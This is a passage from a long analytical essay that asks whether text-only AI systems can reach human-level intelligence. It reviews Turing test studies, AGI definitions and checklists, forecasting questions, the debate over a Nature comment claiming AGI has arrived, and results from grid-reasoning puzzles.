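Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59 per cent. They chose Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over real people was barely statistically significant, but the judges clearly could not reliably identify it as the machine. Conversations now typically ran to 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. The extra messages should have helped the judges if the models had become less convincing after the first few exchanges.

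Temtsin and colleagues got a completely different result with GPT-4-Turbo. They set out to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone had before. They gave judges unlimited time and, for comparison, ran Turing's original game, in which judges try to tell a man from a woman. On their reading of Turing, the machine passes if judges are no better at spotting it than at spotting the man.

The researchers ran 37 games of each kind at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Judges identified the man 43 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, and the machine 97 per cent of the time. The researchers had kept computer scientists and philosophers out of the games with the machine because Turing said the interrogator should not be an expert on machines.

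They attribute the success of models in other studies to the five-minute limit. Their own judges took about 14 minutes on average to decide about the machine, and about 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman. But the length of a game didn't predict whether the judge was right, and GPT-5 and Llama passed comfortably in later 15-minute games, which gave judges about as much time as the earlier judges had chosen to spend deciding about the machine.

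The prompt is a more likely cause. It told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at Canterbury, to make frequent grammatical errors, and also to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences". Few students chat like that. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model. It failed badly with this prompt, but neither that result nor GPT-4.5's 36 per cent shows whether the model tested was capable of doing better.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) used longer games and tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English. The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest instructions for a convincing imitator. The suggested instructions were to play a Finn aged 18 to 35 who leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details, dodges some questions and doesn't understand everything too quickly. The researchers used these as the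 prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human player's answer.

According to Bergen, models could appear human but were less able to work out what that required. By 2026, at least one model could also work this out when asked.

Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finns would identify the model. Of 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which looks like guessing. On the researchers' scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), the average score was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.97 and a margin of error of about 0.33 either way. A true score of 0.36, the top of that range, would mean judges were right about 68 per cent of the time. So the model may have passed, or the judges may have had a real advantage that the study was too small to detect.

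These games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but the judges averaged only about five questions each because they were also answering someone else's questions. They could have asked more in 15 minutes of ordinary chat.

The judges explained each verdict, so the researchers could see what had misled them. Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and used it in 23 verdicts, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Evidence of a body or of access to the physical world was the main basis for only 14 of the 178 verdicts, each by a different judge, and it made no difference to accuracy.

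Human judges can still identify machines by their writing style. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people in group chats told humans from AI with 72 per cent accuracy. The AI players wrote messages more than three times as long as the human ones, which probably made the AI easier to identify.

### Judges that aren't people

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) found little connection between how well AI systems imitate people and how well they score on ordinary tests. The researchers collected answers from 549 people and 26 AI systems on six tasks. Three tasks used language (writing captions for pictures, giving word associations and holding a conversation), and three used vision (naming the main colour of an image, naming objects in it and moving one's gaze around it). In 25,650 trials, 1,126 human judges looked at single answers and said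 whether each came from a person or a machine.

This is a gentler test than Turing's, since most of the judges couldn't ask anything. The researchers also trained simple programs on labelled examples to do the same job. Averaging each judge's success on human answers and on machine answers gives these figures, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

| Task | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
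| Captions | 57 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Conversation | 57 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Naming objects | 58 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Eye movements | 57 per cent | 80 per cent |

The AI judges beat people on word associations too. The program that judged captions was not given the pictures, and the one that judged conversations was given one sentence at a time, while people read the whole exchange. People did better than the programs only on colour.

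Whether a chatbot is indistinguishable from a person depends on the judge. Blenderbot was the hardest chatbot for human judges to spot but the easiest for the AI judge, evidently because its wording had a pattern that a simple program detects and people don't notice. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human judges hadn't been trained.

Zhang and colleagues compared how well captioning systems imitated people with how they scored on accepted measures of caption quality. GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Other pairs of systems fooled people about equally often but had quite different scores. Five captioning systems are a small basis for a general claim, but imitation and accuracy are bound to conflict wherever most people make the same mistake.

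The researchers also had each judge chat live with a person and with GPT-3.5, for one to twenty exchanges. Every judge identified the machine correctly. GPT-3.5 again failed for reasons that have little to do with thinking. It sometimes said it was an artificial intelligence program, and the timing and length of its replies differed from those of people typing on phones.

Training seems to matter a lot for machine judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test by speech, nine general-purpose AI models that take in sound told people from machines correctly 45 per cent of the time on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63 per cent of the time, and human listeners 73 per cent. The speech test differs from the typed ones in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the human listeners could hear voices, a cue that Turing meant the teleprinter to remove.

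### A gold medal and a bet

In 1991, the American inventor Hugh Loebner set up an annual contest that awarded a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars to the most humanlike chatbot. From 1994 the contest also offered a silver medal, worth $25,000, for a program that convinced half of the judges in a typed conversation that it was human. The gold medal and $100,000 were for passing a harder test, in which the program also had to deal with sight and sound.

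The gold medal was originally for passing in text. Temtsin and colleagues explain that the organisers changed this because some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought, and because the organisers believed that a computer needs sensory experience of the world to play it well. The new standard was a version of Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test, the robotic level (T3) of his hierarchy of Turing tests.

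The last contest took place in 2019, and no one had won the silver or gold medal. A chatbot with GPT-4.5's results would have had a strong claim to the silver, but it would have been far from winning a gold medal that required a body. The organisers' second reason for the change now looks mistaken, since Llama does well in the typed game with no sensory experience.

Two technology entrepreneurs have a bet based on the same disagreement. In Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, Mitchell Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bets $20,000 that one will. The winnings go to charity, either the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the Kurzweil Foundation.

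Kapor argued that people learn first from experience, with bodies that act in the world and feel it, and that book learning builds on this. Kurzweil expected machines to pick up much of what they needed by reading. Kapor replied that most of our knowledge of physical, perceptual and emotional experience is tacit, and nobody has written it down because we can't fully put it into words. He thought a machine that had read an entire library would still lack this knowledge, and that a judge would notice.

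Kapor's argument is close to French's of 1990, but has the advantage of considering a machine that learns by reading. Its weakness is the assumption that if nobody has written something down, nobody can learn it from what people have written. Word-vector programs are a counterexample, since they learned that blue is cold from sentences about other things. But language models did worse on bodily movement, which Kapor could fairly claim is the sort of thing he meant.

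The rules of the bet give the judges a much better chance of finding such gaps, because each judge interviews each candidate for two hours (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*). At the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, two hours would allow about 176 messages, or 88 questions from the judge. None of the tests that systems have passed so far comes close to that length, so none settles the bet.

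Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims that a computer had passed. The bet, which runs until 2029, was still open in October 2025, when Metaculus forecasters answering Matthew_Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. On a related question, their middle estimate for when an AI would first pass a long test with well-informed, hostile judges was May 2029.

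### What a rock climber would ask

There is some evidence that the right judge can tell from text that a model has no body. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test, by Segersven and Arminen, in which the judges were rock climbers. The model's answers had the right slang and facts about climbing, but they weren't convincing about fear or the discipline of training.

Judges who climb can ask what it is like to be frightened halfway up a wall. They know roughly what another climber would say and which answers sound like a magazine article, so they have an advantage over a judge who asks a stranger what warmth feels like. The test isn't decisive, because fear is only partly sensory, climbers often write about it, and a later model might do better.

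A judge without a special hobby could use the method behind French's finger experiment and ask about something the other player can find out on the spot. For example, she could ask what moves when someone rests their chin on a table and says "banana". The top of the head goes up and down, because the table holds the jaw still. The judge can learn the answer by trying it first, and a human player with a table can find it in five seconds.

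A model that reasons well may work out the answer to this question from what it knows about jaws, so the judge needs several such questions, all new. Suppose people answer 90 per cent of them correctly, since some will misunderstand or not bother, and a model answers 60 per cent correctly. The judge picks the player with more right answers and tosses a coin if they tie. With four questions, about as many as fit into five minutes, she will identify the person about 83 per cent of the time. Her success rate rises to about 95 per cent with eleven questions, which fit into 15 minutes, and with 88 she would hardly ever be wrong.

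The persona doesn't help the model here. "idk" is a fine answer to a question about the smell of rain, but it's a strange answer to a question that a person could settle with their own chin and a table. Judges who paid attention to dodged questions were among the most accurate in Jones and Bergen's games. The model's best defence is to reason better. If it also worked out 90 per cent of the answers, the judge could only guess, and a text-only system would have passed the hardest kind of sensory question by reasoning.

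Most judges don't ask questions of that kind, so passing the games played so far is evidence of a narrower ability. A model that passes can follow a conversation on whatever the judge brings up, stay in character and guess what a stranger expects of a person, for up to 15 minutes of ordinary chat. No machine could do this a few years earlier. But the judges rarely tested knowledge or reasoning, and the winning prompt told the models to hide what they had of both, so passing is very weak evidence of whether a model can do a person's job.

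Failing says even less about ability. A judge who catches a machine with the banana question has found out that it has no chin.

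## Definitions and checklists of human-level intelligence, and the senses they require

Researchers can test for human-level intelligence without a judge by listing things people can do and checking whether a machine can do them too. These lists test ability, so a machine isn't penalised for doing arithmetic too fast to pass as human. But someone has to choose the items, and if they include recognising a tune or finding the way through a printed maze, a text-only system loses marks because it can't hear or see, however well it reasons.

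Many of these lists serve as definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a score out of 100, using adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people.

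For more than a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which came out of this work, describes a set of broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, each made up of narrower ones, such as remembering a list of digits. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10 points. Reasoning gets no extra weight because, although people's scores on reasoning puzzles predict their scores on other mental tests well, the same need not be true of machines.

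To test long-term memory, for example, the tester gives the system a phone number and asks for it again in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. To test for hallucinations, which are confident statements of things that aren't so, the tester might ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign. (He never fought one.)

The table shows the published scores of two OpenAI models and the highest score a text-only system could get, which is the total for the tasks it could do entirely in text.

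| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Text-only ceiling | What a text-only system can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 | Recognise famous faces and tunes |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 8 | Solve pattern puzzles shown as pictures |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | Keep images, sounds and films in mind |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 6 | Remember faces, voices, films and diagrams |
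| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 8 | Name objects on sight, sketch |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 | Any of it |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 | Any of it |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 9 | Draw with a mouse |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **62** | |

Visual and auditory processing account for 20 of the 38 points that a text-only system cannot earn. The other 18 are spread over abilities whose names don't suggest the senses. Working memory is the most affected of these, since only 2 of its 10 points are for remembering text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave visual memory extra weight partly because their tests of reading and hearing already cover some memory for text and sound.

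The ceiling of 62 applies if the tester is lenient and accepts typed versions of tasks that have both typed and sensory examples. In a test of reaction time, for instance, the system may have to repeat the one capital letter in a string or name the colour of an image. A tester who insisted on pictures and sounds for four of the timed tasks, for recalling a set of items and for a card-sorting test would lower the ceiling to 56. A more generous tester might let the system draw by writing code and give it a few points for a passable drawing of a golden retriever.

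GPT-4 scored zero for sight and hearing, so its 27 is effectively a text-only score. GPT-5 earned 12 of its 57 points on tasks that need the senses. Without those points it would have scored 45, assuming that its points for pattern puzzles came from the typed versions. Of the 43 points it missed, 26 were for tasks that a text-only system can't do. The other 17 were for tasks that can be done in text: 6 for long-term memory, 6 for speed, 4 for hallucinations and 1 for card sorting. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, but they show how much the total depends on the senses.

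### Deaf accountants and forgetful ones

Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory domains from the human model, which covers smell, touch and the sense of movement.

Hendrycks and colleagues' reason is good, but it applies to eyes and ears too. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, half of them for coping with background noise such as a busy pub. Having a natural voice is worth 3, which rewards humanlikeness more than ability. They could fairly answer that rotating an imagined shape is a mental skill, since people can do it with their eyes shut, but visual reasoning accounts for only 2 of the 10 points for visual processing.

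A well-educated woman who was born blind would lose about 20 of the 100 points on these tests as they stand, but nobody would say that she lacked general intelligence. A tester could make the same allowance for a text-only system as examiners make for blind people, and mark it out of 62. On that basis, GPT-5 would have scored nearly three quarters of the points and GPT-4 a little under half.

The weights also penalize a lack of hearing more than an inability to store new memories. A system that can't hear loses at least 12 points, 10 for auditory processing and 2 for auditory working memory, while a system that can't store new memories loses 10. This is odd, because a firm could employ a deaf accountant without much trouble but would struggle with one who couldn't remember clients from one day to the next.

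Reynolds (2025) makes a similar complaint about equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scored 90 per cent for speed and zero for storing memories would get 9 points from the two abilities together, but he doubts that a system that can't retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this, and warn that a system could score 90 overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

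The choice of average also affects the overall score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average of the ten abilities with a measure based on coherence. The geometric mean illustrates how much this sort of change can matter. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A text-only system scores zero on two of the abilities, so its overall score would be zero even if it were excellent at mathematics.

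*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives the body far more weight. It proposes this score for how general a system is:

*G* = ½ × (average cognitive score) + ½ × (sensorimotor score)

The cognitive score averages quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and each item gets 0, 0.5 or 1. A text-only system that was perfect at everything it could attempt would score 0.5 if the tester described the visual problems in words, and 0.375 if the tester used pictures. The same system would get 62, 50, 37.5 or 0 out of 100, depending only on how the tester added up the marks.

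### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind argue that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't a requirement for AGI. They judge a system only by what it can do, not by whether it thinks or understands as people do.

"Levels of AGI" describes five levels of AI. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one does better than everyone. The paper placed the leading chatbots as of September 2023 at the Emerging level, along with Meta's text-only Llama 2.

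Because the framework requires a system to do well on most tasks rather than all of them, a text-only system that did well enough on written work could in principle reach any level without ever seeing a picture. It's impossible to say how well it would have to do, because the framework doesn't include a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues define cognitive tasks as non-physical ones, which doesn't settle whether recognising a friend's voice on the phone should count, since that requires hearing but no arms or legs.

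They also allow that a system may need a body to learn some of the knowledge that cognitive tasks require. If so, systems without bodies will do badly on those tasks and be rated at a lower level without a separate rule about bodies. This seems the right approach, since it leaves the question to the test results.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer and more detailed framework from DeepMind, divides intelligence into ten faculties. The eight basic ones are perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions (such as planning) and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

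For each faculty, testers would give the system a range of tasks it hasn't seen before. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system beats on each faculty. Most of the tests have yet to be built, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to produce some.

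Burnell and colleagues count text as a separate kind of perception, one that people don't have because they read with their eyes or fingertips. They add in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each would probably help. Their detailed list includes sight, hearing, controlling a body, and reading people's faces and tones of voice. It leaves out touch, smell and temperature, though they note that all three could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking.

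A text-only system could beat 99 per cent of people at reasoning and still do very badly at perception. If the perception test gave equal weight to sight, hearing and text, the system could get at most a third of the marks and would score below nearly every adult who can see and hear. Burnell and colleagues write that falling behind people on even one faculty would clearly show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with their footnote. Reporting a separate result for each sense would solve the problem.

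They also mention that some AI systems can perceive their surroundings with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. People can't do this, and they aren't considered less intelligent for it.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasters need criteria that leave little room for argument. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has two questions about when general AI will arrive, each with four criteria that a single system must meet. The stricter question is Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and the other is about "weakly general" AI.

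| Easier question | Stricter question |
|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, including pictures and sound |
| Solve Winograd schemas | Answer exam questions in many subjects |
| Do well on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Solve programming problems |
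| Learn a classic Atari game by watching the screen | Assemble a model car from written instructions |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too large." The system being tested has to say what was too large. The answer depends on how solid objects fit inside each other. People learn this by handling things, but language models learned to answer such questions from text.

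A text-only system could meet two of the four criteria on either question. On the easier question, it could pass the Turing test and solve the schemas, but it couldn't watch a game or read images of a maths exam, even if it excelled at the same problems in typed form. On the stricter question, it could answer the exam questions and write the programs, but it would fail the tests involving the judges' pictures and the car.

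Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the stricter question for a prediction market, specifies that judges and players can exchange images and audio files as people do in ordinary messaging apps. This rules out some tricks that work in typed games. If a judge sent a photograph of her kitchen and asked what was about to fall off the counter, a player posing as a bored teenager would raise suspicion by answering "idk".

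Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four easier criteria as met, with only the Atari game left. By his count, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test (judges took it for the human in 73 per cent of games), GPT-3 met the Winograd schema criterion and GPT-4 met the SAT criterion. But these are three different models, and the question requires one system that can meet all the criteria.

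In October 2025, forecasters expected the easier question to resolve in August 2027 and the stricter one in October 2033. By mid-March 2026, the stricter forecast had moved earlier, to September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. The gap of about six years in October can't all be due to the model car, because two hours with determined judges is also much harder than a short chat. So we can't work out from the forecasts how much delay people expected from the need for a body.

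### Coffee in a strange kitchen

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested a more everyday test, in which a machine goes into a kitchen it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee and the mugs and work out how to use the coffee maker. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, included a harder version in his list of five tasks for AGI, which Morris and colleagues describe. The machine must work as a competent cook in any kitchen, and it must also understand a film. A text-only system could do the other three tasks, which are understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbols.

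The coffee test doesn't separate knowing what to do from being able to do it. A tester could separate them by giving the machine a human assistant who describes what she sees, does exactly as she is told and offers no ideas of her own. A text-only system that got a decent cup of coffee this way would have shown that it could plan and cope with surprises in an unfamiliar place. It still couldn't pour the water itself, but that would be a physical limit, like having both arms in plaster, rather than a lack of intelligence.

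### What people typically do, and what Einstein did

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped popularise the term AGI. Morris and colleagues report that he defined it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg now calls a system at roughly this level "Minimal AGI".

This is a modest standard, since most people can't write a symphony or prove a new theorem. Some definitions are much stricter, such as one collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. But a text-only system could fail even the modest standard. People can typically recognise their mother's face or tell from someone's voice that he is annoyed. If those count as cognitive tasks, a system that can write a symphony in musical notation but can't see or hear is not a minimal AGI.

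Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, has proposed almost the opposite test. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, completed in 1915.

A system that only repeated what physicists had written would fail, because nobody had written down general relativity yet. A system that perfectly predicted what physicists said in 1911 would mostly give their opinions, including the wrong ones. To predict what Einstein would publish in 1915, it would have to work out the theory, just as a model has to find the factors of a large number to predict them.

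The test also puts a text-only system at almost no disadvantage. Astronomers had already published numerical measurements of the small drift in Mercury's orbit that Isaac Newton's theory couldn't explain, and Einstein argued in a 1911 paper that gravity bends light. A physicist could have worked from these publications without ever looking through a telescope, and so could a machine.

Running the test fairly would be difficult. A single footnote added to a reprinted book after 1911 might reveal the answer, and so might a tester who asked whether space could be curved. There is also much less text from before 1911 than from the years since, so a failure might only mean that the system had too little to learn from.

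Mimicry would be a poor explanation for passing this test, and a pass would be very strong evidence of ability. But failing it would be no evidence that a system was below human level, because practically every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. The test is like French's example of a committee that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock.

### The case that it has already happened

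Four researchers, three of them at the University of California San Diego, think AI has reached human level. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argue roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and people have it.
2. We decide that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
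3. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models do as well as people on this sort of evidence.
5. So current language models have general intelligence.

(Leon Bergen, one of the four, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.)

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasoning competently about practical matters. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because very few people achieve it. They consider the first two levels already met.

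They reply to the objection that language models know only words by arguing, much as Lupyan and colleagues did, that language compresses what people know about the world. They add that models can use this knowledge for other things, such as suggesting which experiment a biologist should do next.

Chen and colleagues' full answer to the objection about bodies appears in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They think the objection shows a bias towards humans that people apply only to AI. We would call an alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice, and this did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that general intelligence does not require the ability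 to move.

That conclusion is right, but it doesn't cover the senses. Hawking could see and hear, and he had grown up walking. The alien presumably has some way of perceiving its own planet. Philosophers usually imagine the brain in a vat with a computer feeding it sights and sounds. All three have trouble acting on the world, but none has lived without perceiving it. Chalmers's pure thinker, which has never had any senses, would be a much better example, though most people have weaker intuitions about it than about Hawking.

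Daniel Story, in the same discussion, points out that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss some of those things as a human bias. On their definition, he says, an alien that couldn't control a body might be intelligent but wouldn't have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues could reply that "almost all" leaves room for a few gaps, but it is unclear how many. A text-only system can attempt only 62 per cent of Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist, which is hardly "almost all", even though the checklist leaves out movement. The leading models can also take in images, and some take in sound, so they have a better claim to general intelligence than a text-only system.

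Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that the real reason to require a body is that an intelligent being has to adapt to feedback from its surroundings. This is a better objection than the one Chen and colleagues answered. But a language model can adapt to feedback from outside itself without a body, using only text. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and fix the mistake.

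### Look-up tables and black boxes

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the argument's second step. He imagines an enormous table listing a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would do everything a person can do through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour therefore can't be the definition of intelligence.

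This argument is convincing as a point about definitions but much weaker as a point about real machines. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but says that its size is irrelevant. He adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can do the same job without being so large. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needed to show.

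Maudlin's other argument is better. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple is real, but if she knew that many people had been making convincing fakes, she would be right to look harder. Similarly, good answers from a person with no phone are strong evidence of intelligence, because we know roughly what sort of thing produced them. Chen and colleagues call it a bias to ask more of machines, but Maudlin argues that doing so takes all the evidence into account.

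Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, goes further and objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare them by their outputs. In his view only the person is a black box. We don't fully understand how brains produce intelligent behaviour, and we get our idea of intelligence from people. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens. He thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without supposing that they understand anything.

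If neuroscientists explained, neuron by neuron, how a woman solves a crossword, nobody would conclude that she wasn't intelligent. An explanation of how something works is usually compatible with the claim that it works well. "It predicts tokens" is also a very incomplete explanation of how a language model works. It describes what developers trained the model to do, but not how the model finds the factors of 8633 or spots the bug in a program.

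*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than the answer, and also criticizes Chen and colleagues for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The second criticism is fair, since people use "AGI" for everything from holding a conversation to running a company. Whether a model has human-level ability at a given task, such as arithmetic, is a narrower question that can be tested without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

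Vannacci and Maudlin are right that a language model may give a good answer by repeating what a person wrote, an explanation that doesn't apply to someone in an exam hall. A tester can deal with this by asking new questions. But Vannacci asks for evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour. He says machines could in principle have general intelligence, but no computer program could meet this standard, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does.

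## The same puzzles given as text and as pictures

When a system fails a puzzle given as a picture, it may have misread the picture or reasoned badly about what it saw. A tester can try to find out which by giving it the same puzzle in writing. If the system solves the written version, it can do the reasoning and probably misread the picture. If it fails both, reading the picture correctly might not have been enough, though the written version can be harder to reason about than the picture.

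### Two boxes, one with a gap

In this small example, the grid on the left turns into the grid on the right, and the solver has to work out the rule.

```
⬛🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦⬛      ⬛🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦⬛
⬛🟦⬛🟦⬛🟦⬛🟦⬛  →   ⬛🟦🟨🟦⬛🟦⬛🟦⬛
⬛🟦⬛🟦⬛🟦⬛⬛⬛      ⬛🟦🟨🟦⬛🟦⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦⬛      ⬛🟦🟦🟦⬛🟦🟦🟦⬛
```

Most sighted people can see at a glance that the closed box has filled with yellow and the box with a gap has not. (Real puzzles come with several examples, to rule out rules like "fill the box on the left".) Now try applying the rule to a new grid, in which 0 means black, 1 means blue and 4 means yellow:

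```
1 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1
1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1
1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1
1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1
```

Three of the 0s should become 4s: the eighth number in the second row, and the seventh and eighth in the third. This is much easier to see in colour:

```
🟦🟦🟦🟦⬛⬛🟦🟦🟦
🟦⬛⬛🟦⬛🟦🟦⬛🟦
🟦⬛🟦🟦⬛🟦⬛⬛🟦
🟦⬛⬛⬛⬛🟦🟦🟦🟦
```

A language model receives the rows joined into a single string. Cells that are side by side in the picture are also neighbours in the string, but a cell and the one below it are nine numbers apart. To tell whether a 0 is inside a closed shape, the model has to check the numbers one place and nine places away in both directions, then do the same for every other 0 it reaches. This trail of 0s leads down to the bottom row and out in the grid on the left, but stops after three cells in the one on the right.

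A model can compare any two numbers in its input, so the search is possible. But it has to work out what a sighted person sees, just as a system without a tongue has to work out the answer to the lemon question.

### Intelligence as learning quickly

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced grid puzzles of this kind in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. If a program needs a million practice games to reach a standard that a child reaches in an afternoon, then on Chollet's view the program is less intelligent than the child, even if it later plays better than she does.

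The tests, now called ARC-AGI, are meant to rely only on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed. The newest version excludes letters, numbers, pictures of real things like flowers and keys, and conventions such as green for "go". No question depends on having tasted or smelled anything, so the tests are unusually fair to a system without senses. People see the puzzles as coloured squares, but nearly all evaluations give them to models as rows of numbers.

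The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds, and the best entry in that year's contest solved 24 per cent of them. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.5 per cent on the original test and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

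Contest entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, have improved almost as much. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, with a top score of 91.25. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one entry in which a language model writes and tests a small program for each puzzle, so it handles the grids as data, much as a programmer would.

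### ConceptARC in numbers and in pictures

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same puzzles as text and as pictures. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". The people in the comparison saw pictures and drew their answers with an editing tool, while the models always had to answer in rows of numbers.

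| | Given numbers | Given pictures | Given pictures and allowed to run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1 per cent | 5.6 per cent | 29.2 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 per cent | 4.2 per cent | 5.8 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 per cent | 5.2 per cent | 6.9 per cent |
| People | | 73 per cent | |

When the puzzles were given as numbers, o3 did slightly better than people. All three models failed almost completely on the picture versions, although they can take in images. An earlier study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), also found that the version of GPT-4 that took images did substantially worse than the text-only one.

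The picture scores understate how well the models could see the grids, because an answer counts only if every cell is correct. A model that reads each cell of a 10 × 10 grid correctly 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get the whole grid right only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The models also often got the size of the grid wrong, and o3 did better with code partly because it could use image-processing software to measure the picture.

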